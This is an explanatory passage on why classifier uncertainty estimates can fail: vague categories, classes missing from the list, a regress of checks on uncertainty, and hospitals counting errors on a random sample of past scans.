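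Some categories have no sharp boundary, so better measurement doesn't always resolve such disputes. Le Mouël, Courtillot and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the evolution of the concept of probability* that probability requires well-defined propositions and cannot express vagueness in the concepts themselves. They present fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, as a way to express that vagueness. A mildly enlarged heart might count as "enlarged" to degree 0.6, which is different from a 60% chance that it exceeds a fixed limit. But a hospital deciding whether to treat still needs a cut-off, and setting one involves a value judgement, as Höltgen notes about how much rain counts as "no rain".

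The correct answer may also be missing from the classifier's list, as when a scan shows an infection but the only classes are normal, benign growth and malignant growth. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (Fauriat, 2026) argues that what a model's categories leave out "does not appear at all" as uncertainty. Fauriat says a language model generated the prose of this review. The review repeats the philosophers' story of a turkey that is fed every morning and becomes steadily more confident of its next meal, until it is slaughtered for a holiday. The turkey's statistics are sound, but they don't include the possibility of slaughter.

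Detectors catch some new classes that appear during use, so "at all" is too strong for classifiers. However, they would miss an infection that looks just like a benign growth on the scan.

### Uncertainty about the uncertainty

An estimated error probability can also be wrong, and a second model could estimate how reliable it is. Suppose the classifier estimates a 3% chance that its prediction is wrong, and the second model estimates a 90% chance that this figure is right and a 10% chance that the true figure is 30%. The combined chance of error is then $0.9 \times 3\% + 0.1 \times 30\% = 5.7\%$. But the second model's 90% may also be wrong, and checking it would take a third model with its own assumptions.

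Johnson and colleagues show how this can fail, using an artificial problem with plenty of data. An ensemble and a Gaussian process (a method that estimates its own uncertainty from assumptions about how smoothly probabilities vary) both gave low uncertainty estimates in a region where their predictions were wrong. Neither could represent the true pattern, so more data lowered their uncertainty estimates without correcting their predictions. Fauriat argues that no higher-level check can end the regress, because every check depends on an assumption about which possibilities matter.

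A hospital can stop the regress for a group of past cases by counting errors. If it checks a random sample of 1,000 answers that the classifier gave with 97% confidence and finds 30 errors, the error rate for all such answers was probably between 2% and 4%. This calculation needs no assumptions about how the classifier works, only a random sample and an agreed way of deciding which answers were wrong. But it gives the rate for the whole group, and the rate may be different for scans from portable machines, which would make up about 100 of the 1,000.
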